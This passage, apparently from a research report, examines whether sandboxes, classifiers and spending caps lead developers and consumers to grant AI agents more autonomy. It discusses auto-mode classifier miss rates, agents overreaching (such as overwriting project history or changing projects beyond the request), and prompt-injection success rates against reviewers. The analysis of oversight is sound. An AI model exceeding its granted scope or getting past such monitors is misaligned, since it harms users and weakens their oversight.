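The figure doesn't show what happens to the remaining prompts either. If users refuse 7 of the original 100 and the sandbox removes only requests they would have approved, all 7 refusals are among the 16 prompts that remain. Users would then accept 56% of prompts, and each one would deserve attention. We don't know whether people give them that attention. The 97% acceptance rate comes from after the sandbox was introduced, but the sandbox is optional, so the rate mixes people who use it with people who don't.

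How many approval prompts a sandbox removes also depends on the work. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a discussion on the code editor Cursor's forum, one user complained that sandboxed commands kept failing and always ended in a request for approval. This user needed the terminal mainly for cloud services and integration tests, and had gone back to a list of permitted commands without a sandbox. Cursor replied that the sandbox limits the damage when the model takes an unexpected path. One complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a sandbox doesn't replace step-by-step approval for people whose ordinary work crosses its boundary.

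Someone also has to set the boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that every remedy for approval fatigue in current products either widens what the agent may do or relies on a correctly configured sandbox. Users may not want to do the configuring. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues let 113 participants write standing rules for an agent before supervising a simulated day of its actions. The participants chose "ask" for most of the rules, which sent those decisions back to approval prompts. Their rules also blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

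A small experiment comes closer to the behavioural version. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system in which choosing "always allow" gives an agent standing permission only within a boundary, such as one folder. In the ordinary version, the same choice covers everything the tool can do. The 16 participants granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often when a boundary applied. They chose whether to grant these permissions, so the result doesn't follow from the design as the 84% does. But the system also offered different options from the ordinary prompt, and clearer wording may explain part of the increase. Most participants said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts.

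### The classifier as a comparison

Auto mode also reduces the number of questions, but with a soft constraint. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

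The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the reasoning step cut the share of benign actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overreach to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed overreach so that the agent could keep working. A sandbox also blocks harmless actions, such as the download from an unlisted server, but the developer can fix that by adding one address while every other unlisted address stays blocked.

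In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

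Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. For users who had switched off all prompts, blocking 83% of these actions rather than none is a large improvement. But users who read every request carefully might have caught more than 83%, so they could lose protection by switching. Anthropic therefore recommended auto mode over running without checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

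By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that few people review carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all prompts switched off. That month Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscribers, but still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The 89% doesn't mean that the classifier had improved since the earlier test, because the study's commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 overreaching actions in the earlier test often looked like sensible problem-solving.

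Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users also produced about 25% more pull requests. But people could choose their mode, so auto mode users may already have been more productive, or may have given the agent less dangerous work. If auto mode did cause the extra output, a soft constraint can also increase delegation, and whether a limit is hard matters less than the behavioural version suggests.

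### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

Other makers of coding agents also combine a sandbox with a classifier. OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox by default, and a reviewing agent answers requests to cross its boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this agent leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. Cursor chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of permitted commands. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the aim was to reduce interactions while keeping the existing level of security. Users can still choose to approve every action.

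| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the sandbox | 84% fewer approval prompts | 92.8% of actions run inside it without review | Agents stop 40% less often |
| What the classifier blocks | 0.4% of benign actions | About 1% of the actions it reviews | About 4% of the actions it reviews |
| Interruptions that remain | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks | About 3 per 10,000 actions | At least one in about 7% of chats |

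The companies count different things, so these figures can't rank the products. All of them come from the companies themselves.

The Codex figures are the most useful for judging what a hard limit contributes. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative to 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about 3. It would have stopped about once every 14 actions with only the sandbox, but with the reviewer added it stopped about once every 3,300.

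The sandbox thus removed most of the potential questions, but an agent that stops every 14 actions still can't run unattended overnight. Long unattended runs became practical only with a soft constraint. The sandbox still helped, because the reviewer had to judge 720 actions instead of 10,000 and had fewer chances to make a mistake. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

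Cursor's classifier can open a script and read it before deciding, so it could look inside `setup.py`. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say they ran the same test cases repeatedly to find ones where the classifier's answer changed. If it allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that its instructions were too vague. A fixed list of network addresses gives the same answer every time. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the classifier as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

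Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT model with OpenAI's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Most of Claude's protection came from the models' training rather than the classifier, since Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models when they ran with no permission checks.

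### Users who cannot judge a command

An approval prompt is only useful if the person reading it understands the request. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read shell commands, knows which ones delete files and already often installs software from strangers. Anthropic therefore launched it with the simplest defence: it could read without approval but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and Anthropic later added the sandbox.

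Some users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, may never have seen a shell command. Asking them to approve a command that finds and deletes temporary files would make them responsible for a risk they can't assess. Anthropic instead built the first version around a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could reach the folder the user had selected and little else on the real computer, and passwords were kept outside the virtual machine. No part of the system could grant an exception, so a tired user could not approve one without thinking.

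Because of the fixed boundary, Cowork became unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine so that Claude could help fix the fault, but the code that the agent runs stayed inside. Users can also choose how much access the agent has within the folder. One mode lets it change files but not delete them.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, is at the far end of this range. It runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. The agent can do almost no damage to the user's computer, but it can't do much useful work there either. Anthropic's general rule is that isolation should match the user's ability to supervise.

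Under this rule, the people least able to supervise an agent get the firmest limits and few requests for approval. A Cowork user whose agent works alone all afternoon hasn't necessarily decided to trust it, because Anthropic made most of that decision when it designed the product. Something similar is true of developers using Claude Code on the web, where each session runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Simon Willison, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025), described the web product as in effect a sandboxed version of the setting that skips all permission prompts.

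The testers' results also weaken the case for relying on developers' expertise, because someone who has stopped reading commands is unlikely to catch a dangerous one, even if they would have understood it. Products have also come to rely less on that expertise. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so a model now reviews actions for many users who could not have judged a command themselves.

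### Access that became routine

Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused a year earlier. The company says better safeguards and training have made a failure less likely, but the potential damage has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access.

In the threshold rule, *p* fell and *L* rose, whereas a cap on losses would have lowered *L*. Better models and safeguards (many of them soft) that make failures less likely therefore explain the change at least as well as hard limits do. Anthropic argues that control over an agent's environment can justify giving it powerful abilities, but this example doesn't isolate that effect.

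OpenAI's internal rules show a closer link between limits and autonomy. Its published configuration requires Codex to run inside a sandbox, allows only expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees can't choose full access. Within those limits, OpenAI turned on the reviewing agent, and by April 2026 most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed, ran in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewing agent increased OpenAI's confidence in long tasks without a human watching. The sandbox was a condition for this autonomy, but OpenAI credits the increase to the reviewing agent, which is a soft constraint.

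## How much autonomy developers grant to coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI set the limits for agents inside their own companies, but many developers elsewhere choose their own settings. If the behavioural version of the claim is right, these developers will grant an agent more autonomy once a hard limit protects them. The evidence on this comes from usage records, surveys of current practice and surveys of preferences, and it is not always consistent.

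### Auto-approve and experience

In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, experienced Claude Code users ran full auto-approve about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupted the agent more. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750, the point at which use of auto-approve had doubled, so the users at the top of the range are very heavy users. Some of them may have preferred auto-approve from the start, and more cautious users may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Part of the rise could therefore come from differences in which users remained, rather than from users changing their habits.

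The longest turns also grew between late September 2025 and early January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than that, so a typical developer who writes 20 prompts a day would see one about every 50 days. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

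Neither trend is much evidence about hard limits, because Anthropic grouped users by experience, not by whether they used a sandbox. Its sandbox was optional, so some people on auto-approve may have used it and others not. The data do show that more experienced users use auto-approve more often, and someone who has watched an agent complete hundreds of tasks has reason to trust it regardless of any sandbox. The longest turns grew smoothly, which is evidence against a single model or sandbox release as the cause, but gradual adoption of a sandbox could still explain the growth.

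Anthropic also examined actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but this figure counts both restricted permissions and human approval as safeguards, so it can't show whether one replaces the other. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, which would lead people to grant more autonomy with or without hard constraints.

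Hard limits can shorten the time an agent works alone. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it needed credentials, tokens or access it didn't have. A developer who withholds a password and turns on auto-approve has granted more autonomy by one measure, but the agent may soon stop to ask for the password.

### Newer usage data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user knew the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Some of this gap reflects differences in the work. Among sessions with similar tasks, users and models, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. Users made about 70% of the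 decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they mostly delegated the execution.

Independent data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The share of all sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

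These developers kept supervising. They interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts, and objections were about as common when the agent wrote nearly all the code. However, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote the code. The projects may differ in other ways, so Baumann and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that delegation caused the vulnerabilities, but it shows why a rise in autonomy can't be treated as a rise in safety. The logs also come from volunteers who are early adopters and may supervise differently from other developers.

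OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the size of the tasks people hand over. In May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, by a model's estimate. Codex runs in a sandbox by default, so many of these users probably had a hard limit, but the study has no comparison group without one. It also doesn't measure what users allowed Codex to do without asking.

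The best recent evidence on permissions comes from Claude Code's settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many more allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

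None of these settings adds a limit. Some users may also have had a sandbox, but the settings suggest that many developers will grant a lot of autonomy just to avoid being asked for approval. Developers therefore do not need a hard limit to grant autonomy, though one could still lead them to grant more.

Figures from after August 2026, when auto mode became the default, will be harder to interpret because a session without approval prompts may reflect Anthropic's choice as much as the user's.

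### What developers say they would accept

Developers sound more cautious when asked what they want. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy each answer accepted, and human coders largely agreed with the models on a sample. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect or to give the AI a smaller role. Another 10% would let the AI go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and 16% accepted full automation.

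This is compatible with the finding that 62% of Claude Code users had skipped prompts, because the Microsoft developers were mostly describing approval of a piece of work, such as a design or a set of tests, whereas Claude Code's prompts concern single commands. A developer can let every command run and still read the result before merging it. Together, the findings suggest that developers give up control of the steps sooner than control of the outcome.

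Developers with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of software development made no difference. Developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning than in coding, and more in testing and code review. Those who felt accountable for a task were also less willing to let AI produce the work itself. One developer said that approving code in review "puts my name on it". A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but the developer is still accountable for the result.

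Choudhuri and colleagues asked people at a company that encourages AI use about their wishes for the coming years. They excluded 412 otherwise valid participants whose written answers were empty or too thin to classify. The questions did not mention sandboxes or other limits, so the answers can't show whether a limit would have changed them.

### The survey of 203 developers

Wu and colleagues asked instead about the agents developers already use. They recruited participants for five weeks in August and September 2026, mostly through social media posts and referrals. To reach people outside North America, they also used Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6.

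Wu and colleagues excluded most of the 583 submissions. Basic checks removed 122, including 43 duplicates and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The survey was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, but completion times from the social media and referral channel fell into a fast group and a slow group, which a statistical model separated at about 13 minutes. The researchers excluded the 251 responses in the fast group, and seven more after reading the remaining suspicious cases.

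The final sample had 203 people, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific. The time limit probably removed some honest developers who answered quickly, but it removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups. Half the respondents used agents every day, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and variation from developers who treat particular activities differently from their peers.

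In the Microsoft survey, the type of task clearly affected how much autonomy developers accepted, but task type and all the other measured factors together explained only about 7% of the variation. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. So in both surveys, who the developer is matters more than what the task is. Hard limits could be part of the reason, since some developers may use a sandbox for everything while others never use one, but temperament, experience or an employer's rules could also contribute.

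A sandbox seems to address only some of the reasons developers give for intervening. Wu and colleagues found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A sandbox can block some destructive commands, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can still write the wrong program inside it.

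Developers answered open questions about what would make them willing to grant more autonomy and what single thing they would fix or add. Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| What developers asked for | To grant more autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 115 (66%) | 58 (60%) |
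| Observable agents | 61 (35%) | 13 (13%) |
| Bounded agents | 60 (34%) | 11 (11%) |
| Reversible agents | 34 (19%) | 8 (8%) |

On autonomy, 104 answers (59%) asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Fewer wanted hard limits. An observable agent shows what it is doing and why, which doesn't restrict it. The "bounded" category includes restricted access but also approval checkpoints, the kind of supervision that hard limits are supposed to replace. Sandboxes come under "reversible". If observability is excluded, between 34% and 54% of the answers remain, depending on how much the other two categories overlap, and only some of those concerned hard limits.

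Some developers described the behavioural version almost exactly. One wanted to decide what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned bounds when asked about autonomy and 12% when asked what to fix. Requests for reliability were about equally common in answers to both questions. Developers therefore seem to connect bounds with autonomy in particular, although the question about what to fix asked for only one change, which left less room to mention them.

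### More autonomy without more safeguards

Wu and colleagues found no link, in any of their 110 pairings, between developers granting more autonomy and reporting more safeguards. Such a link should appear if limits lead developers to grant more autonomy.

Approval without close review did rise with autonomy. Wu and colleagues compared the 11 activities with seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. In 48 of the 77 pairings, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved the action without looking closely. The correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

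The survey may have found no link between safeguards and autonomy partly because its measures were coarse. The most common safeguard was requiring approval or warnings before risky actions (63%), followed by restricting the agent's access (53%) and adding human review for high-risk changes (50%). Only restricted access resembles a hard limit, and a developer might select that option whether they use a sandbox or just a line in the agent's instructions. Respondents also reported their safeguards in general, not for each activity. Someone who uses a sandbox only for testing, and grants autonomy only there, would report the same safeguard as someone who uses one everywhere.

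The sample was also too small to detect a weak effect of a single safeguard. By a rough calculation, a safeguard that increased autonomy in all 11 activities would need a correlation of about 0.2 to be significant after correcting for 110 tests. An effect of 0.16 across most of the safeguards would probably have shown up, as it did for hasty approvals. The survey is therefore fair evidence against a broad effect of safeguards, but weaker evidence against an effect of sandboxes in particular.

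The answers are also self-reported, and people can overestimate their own care. In addition, respondents who tend to choose high numbers would report both high autonomy and frequent hasty approval, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated. This habit can't fully explain the correlation, because autonomy in documentation and research showed no link with hasty approval.

About half the respondents worked with proprietary or confidential code. Their employers may require them to restrict an agent's access and also forbid them to leave it unattended. Limits could then be associated with less autonomy even if they lead people to grant more.

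The null result may also reflect a real absence of effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. That would fit the Claude Code settings, where many users removed prompts without adding a limit.

The survey also had no question about what protection was in place when developers approved an action without close review, so its results can't distinguish sensible shortcuts inside a sandbox from complacency.

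### Permission decisions and the sandbox

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about the environment an agent works in, using a survey based on interviews held between June and August 2026. The 107 respondents who continued to the questions on permissions were given a list of conditions and chose those that would make them more likely to grant a request. An isolated environment (82.2%) and a clearly bounded scope (81.3%) were chosen less often than read-only access (98.1%) but much more often than trust in the tool or its vendor (57.0%).

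*Delegating or Doing?*, by contrast, found that trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. It studied the delegation of whole tasks, while Salerno and colleagues asked about single permissions. Perhaps people need to trust an agent before they give it a task, and then consider mainly the possible damage when it asks to run a command. If so, a sandbox would affect how closely people supervise an agent more than what work they give it.

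The 82.2% is also partly a result of the survey format, because most people agree that isolation matters when a survey lists it as a reason. When Wu and colleagues let developers answer in their own words, 66% mentioned reliability and only 34% mentioned bounds of any kind. Most developers seem to endorse limits, but fewer think of them first.

Salerno and colleagues' interviews include a few accounts of actual behaviour. Besides the three practitioners who paid less attention to requests inside a sandbox, others supervised less within set boundaries but did not stop supervising entirely. One let an agent write unit tests inside a working directory with little monitoring, and some gave blanket approval while keeping certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. These accounts fit the behavioural version, but the practitioners may have chosen boundaries because they already wanted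 to supervise less.

Limits on an agent don't always put people at ease. One practitioner, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive, remained wary of deletions even though the agent was confined. Another gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

Some developers may refuse certain permissions in any environment. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator rights. A hard limit could still help these people, because an agent that cannot reach the data can do other work without anyone watching for requests to access it. One respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time.

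About half the respondents (50.5%) said they set limits in advance, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. If these were largely the same people, the behavioural version would gain some support. Salerno and colleagues published only the totals, so the overlap is unknown.

### How far the behavioural version holds

Developers say limits would make them grant agents more autonomy, and a few say limits already have. There is much less evidence from behaviour. The usage records show that autonomy rises with experience, but they don't separate people who had a hard limit from people who didn't. The one survey that compared autonomy with safeguards found no link. Only the small experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* suggests that limits increase autonomy, and clearer wording may explain part of its result.

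The behavioural version therefore describes what many developers want, but it remains unproven that they act this way. Any effect is probably smaller than the 82.2% suggests, because convenience and experience also lead people to grant autonomy, and many developers care more about whether the agent understands the task than about what it could destroy.

AI companies already have the data for a better test. Anthropic could follow the same users before and after they turn on the sandbox, and compare them with equally experienced users who don't. It would learn more from companies where an administrator turns the sandbox on for everyone, because the developers there did not choose it.

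When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it at first left the mode optional for enterprise customers. Comparing them with individual and team subscribers before and after the change could help to show what people do when a soft constraint replaces permission prompts. Anthropic could measure the effect of a hard limit by introducing a default sandbox in the same staggered way. It would need to measure something other than prompts, such as the difficulty of the tasks people hand over or the folders and accounts they open to the agent.

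## Spending limits, perceived control and everyday tasks

A hard limit reduces what a user can lose and may also increase perceived control, but either effect can occur without the other. If a bank caps an agent's payments without telling the customer, the customer is safer but feels no more in control. A customer who only types a cap into the agent's instructions may feel more in control than they are. Most consumers can't estimate how often an agent fails or what a failure would cost, so perceived control may influence them more than a calculation of expected losses.

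### Control over an imperfect algorithm

The idea that a little control makes people accept an imperfect machine comes largely from research on forecasting. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In the first experiment, 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students had scored on a maths test. They could earn up to 5 dollars for accuracy and could use a statistical model, and everyone learned that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

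Some participants had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or ignore the model. Others, if they chose the model, could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles or overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. People who could make these changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and they made better forecasts as a result.

A second experiment varied how much people could adjust the forecasts, but this had little effect on their choices. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome rather than as much as possible. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the algorithm was better at forecasting than they were.

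Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same effect with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Their model was off by about 80 bicycles when average demand was 190, yet people chose it significantly more often if they could adjust its predictions by up to 50. Showing some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day increased its use only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Only 180 participants chose whether to use the model, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the charts.

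These experiments restricted how far people could change the model's forecast, whereas a sandbox or spending cap restricts the agent, and the user does nothing while it works. The closest equivalent to an adjustable forecast is an approval prompt that lets the user edit an email before the agent sends it. The experiments therefore support keeping people involved in each decision at least as much as they support a hard limit that makes their involvement unnecessary.

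If people are equally insensitive to the size of a limit, perceived control could also mislead them. In the threshold example, a $1,000 cap made delegation worthwhile and a $5,000 cap did not. Someone who mainly wants a cap to exist might treat the two alike. This is conjecture, since the experiments did not involve caps on losses.

### An agent that cannot see private data

An experiment with 450 US adults comes closer to testing a limit on an agent. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent spoke for each participant in a text chat. The chat was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with two relatives. AI models played the colleagues and relatives. Beforehand, participants supplied real information about themselves, including three things they would not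 want colleagues or relatives to know, such as a medical appointment or credit-card debt.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the agent, with 50 people in each group. Depending on the version, the agent could access all of the participant's information, everything except the items marked private, or none of it. The versions also differed in autonomy: the agent asked the participant to approve or edit every message, paused only when a detector flagged something sensitive, or sent everything by itself. Participants learned before the chat what data their agent could access and what control they kept.

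Barring the agent from private items was a hard constraint. The system never passed those items to the model, so the agent could not reveal them no matter what anyone asked. The pause was a soft constraint because it relied on another model to detect sensitive content. Across the experiment, that model missed about 16% of the messages that disclosed something private.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it for similar meetings on seven-point scales. When the agent asked every time, barring it from private items raised trust by 0.88 points and willingness by 1.10 points compared with full access. Giving the agent no personal data had about the same effect, raising both ratings by 0.97 points.

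The advantage depended on how the agent handled approval. The table shows estimated willingness for each version relative to the agent that had full access and asked for approval every time.

| Data the agent could reach | Asks before every message | Pauses at sensitive messages | Sends everything itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | +0.67 | −0.14 |
| Everything except private items | +1.10 | +0.72 | +1.01 |
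| Nothing | +0.97 | +0.96 | +0.57 |

For the pausing agent, barring private items raised willingness by only 0.05 points. Perhaps people see little need for the limit when the agent already stops at the right moments.

If limits make people accept more autonomy, the limit should help an agent that acts alone more than one that asks every time. It helped them about equally, by 1.15 and 1.10 points respectively. The difference between those gains is uncertain by about one point in either direction, so the limit may still affect how much autonomy people accept. But these results suggest that it made the agent more attractive in general, without making people more willing to give up approval.

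Zhang and colleagues measured perceived control with questions about who could see and use the participant's information. At full access, perceived control was 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale with the agent that paused at sensitive messages than with the agent that asked every time, even though asking every time gave participants more opportunities to intervene. The researchers suggest that constant approval causes decision fatigue. But each agent sent only five messages, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pausing at a sensitive message may also reassure people that the agent can detect private information.

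Having the agent ask every time no longer seemed to be a disadvantage when it could not access private items. In that group, 86% of participants felt in control, and no other group had a higher share. The share was lowest, at 42%, among people whose agent had full access and sent everything itself.

Greater perceived control did not clearly make people more willing to use the agent. Participants were 0.67 points more willing to use the pausing agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.44 more points of willingness, so a 0.48-point gain in control would account for only about 0.2 points of willingness. This link is a correlation. Participants rated control and willingness in the same survey, and those who liked the agent may have rated both highly.

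The comparison between full access and barred data is close to a test of the behavioural version of the claim, because it combined random assignment with a real hard limit that participants knew about. Its main weakness is that every agent with full access disclosed at least one private item, and 2.4 on average, so participants in those groups had just experienced the harm that the limit prevents. That is different from being reassured by a limit before anything goes wrong. To isolate the reassurance, researchers would need a group whose agent had full access but disclosed nothing.

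Participants in the experiment were also each assigned a level of autonomy and asked for their opinion of it, so they could not respond to the limit by switching off approval, which is the behaviour the claim is about.

The evidence that hard limits protect private information is stronger. Agents barred from the private items disclosed none of them. Another 100 participants had an agent with full access and could edit its messages before they went out. Of these, 65 noticed that the messages contained sensitive information, and 58 of those removed at least one private item. Of the other 42, 35 didn't notice the information and 7 noticed it but removed nothing, even though they had marked it as private themselves minutes earlier.

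### How a spending limit works

Capping the money an agent can spend is the equivalent, for purchases, of limiting the data it can see. When an agent pays by card, the shop sends the amount through a card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank can decline anything above the cap, even if a dishonest seller has misled the agent.

The agent can also use a token instead of the real card number. A token is a substitute number that the payment system accepts only under certain conditions, such as at one shop or up to a certain amount. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025) advises banks to prepare "agent-ready tokens" and advises digital wallet providers to build in agent permissions and spending controls. Visa has a commercial interest in this, since it offers a payment service for agents.

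A payment mandate is a more detailed limit that records what the agent may buy, for example running shoes for less than 100 dollars before Friday. The user usually signs it digitally, and a shop or payment company can check the purchase against it before taking the money. Software can check the price and the date, but someone or something has to judge whether the shoes suit a customer with wide feet. A mandate can therefore be a hard constraint on price and date but a soft one on suitability. It also needs a limit on total spending, as the case of the forty orders showed.

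Current models seem to respect a price limit in their instructions, at least in ordinary conditions. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models shopping tasks with instructions that stated the user's price ceiling. When a product cost 20% more than the ceiling, the models went ahead in only 0.4% of cases. Below the ceiling, the price hardly mattered. Under instructions that encouraged autonomy, they went ahead in 91–99% of cases, whether the product cost 12% or 90% of the ceiling.

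A cap at the bank would be much safer against hidden instructions from a seller, which these tests did not include. But neither kind of cap prevents a bad purchase below the limit. Even when told that a product was a poor match for the user's taste, the models went ahead with the purchase in 89% of cases.

### What consumers say about agents that pay

Several companies have surveyed consumers about shopping agents, and all of them sell something related to the answers. YouGov, which sells survey research, worked with a Visa executive to survey 1,000 Americans. Of these, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let an AI make purchases for them. Of that group, 81% would not be comfortable with the agent spending more than $100 without authorisation. The other 19% are about 8% of everyone surveyed.

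YouGov also reports that 48% of likely users would not let an agent spend more than 25 dollars. This conflicts with its own breakdown, in which 14% of men and 26% of women preferred a limit below 25 dollars, or about 20% overall. The answers suggest that many people can name an amount they would let an agent spend, but they cover only people who were already likely to use one, so they don't show that a cap would persuade anyone.

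Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* addresses the question more directly. Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, surveyed online adults in the US, the UK and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Their recurring concerns were loss of control, errors and liability, distrust of the agent's decisions, and data security and privacy. A spending cap limits the cost of an error, but it doesn't determine who pays for it or protect the customer's data.

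Forrester's result shows that a cap isn't enough to make most people comfortable, but it may still have an effect. The public summary gives no figure for how many people would be uncomfortable without limits. If 90% would be, limits would make a considerable difference.

Other surveys can't supply the missing figure. Gartner (2026), which also sells research and advice, asked 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even in lower-stakes categories such as household supplies. The gap between that figure and the quarter of Forrester's respondents who were not uncomfortable doesn't show that limits more than double acceptance. Gartner asked about deciding what to buy, Forrester asked about completing the payment, and some of Forrester's quarter may have been undecided.

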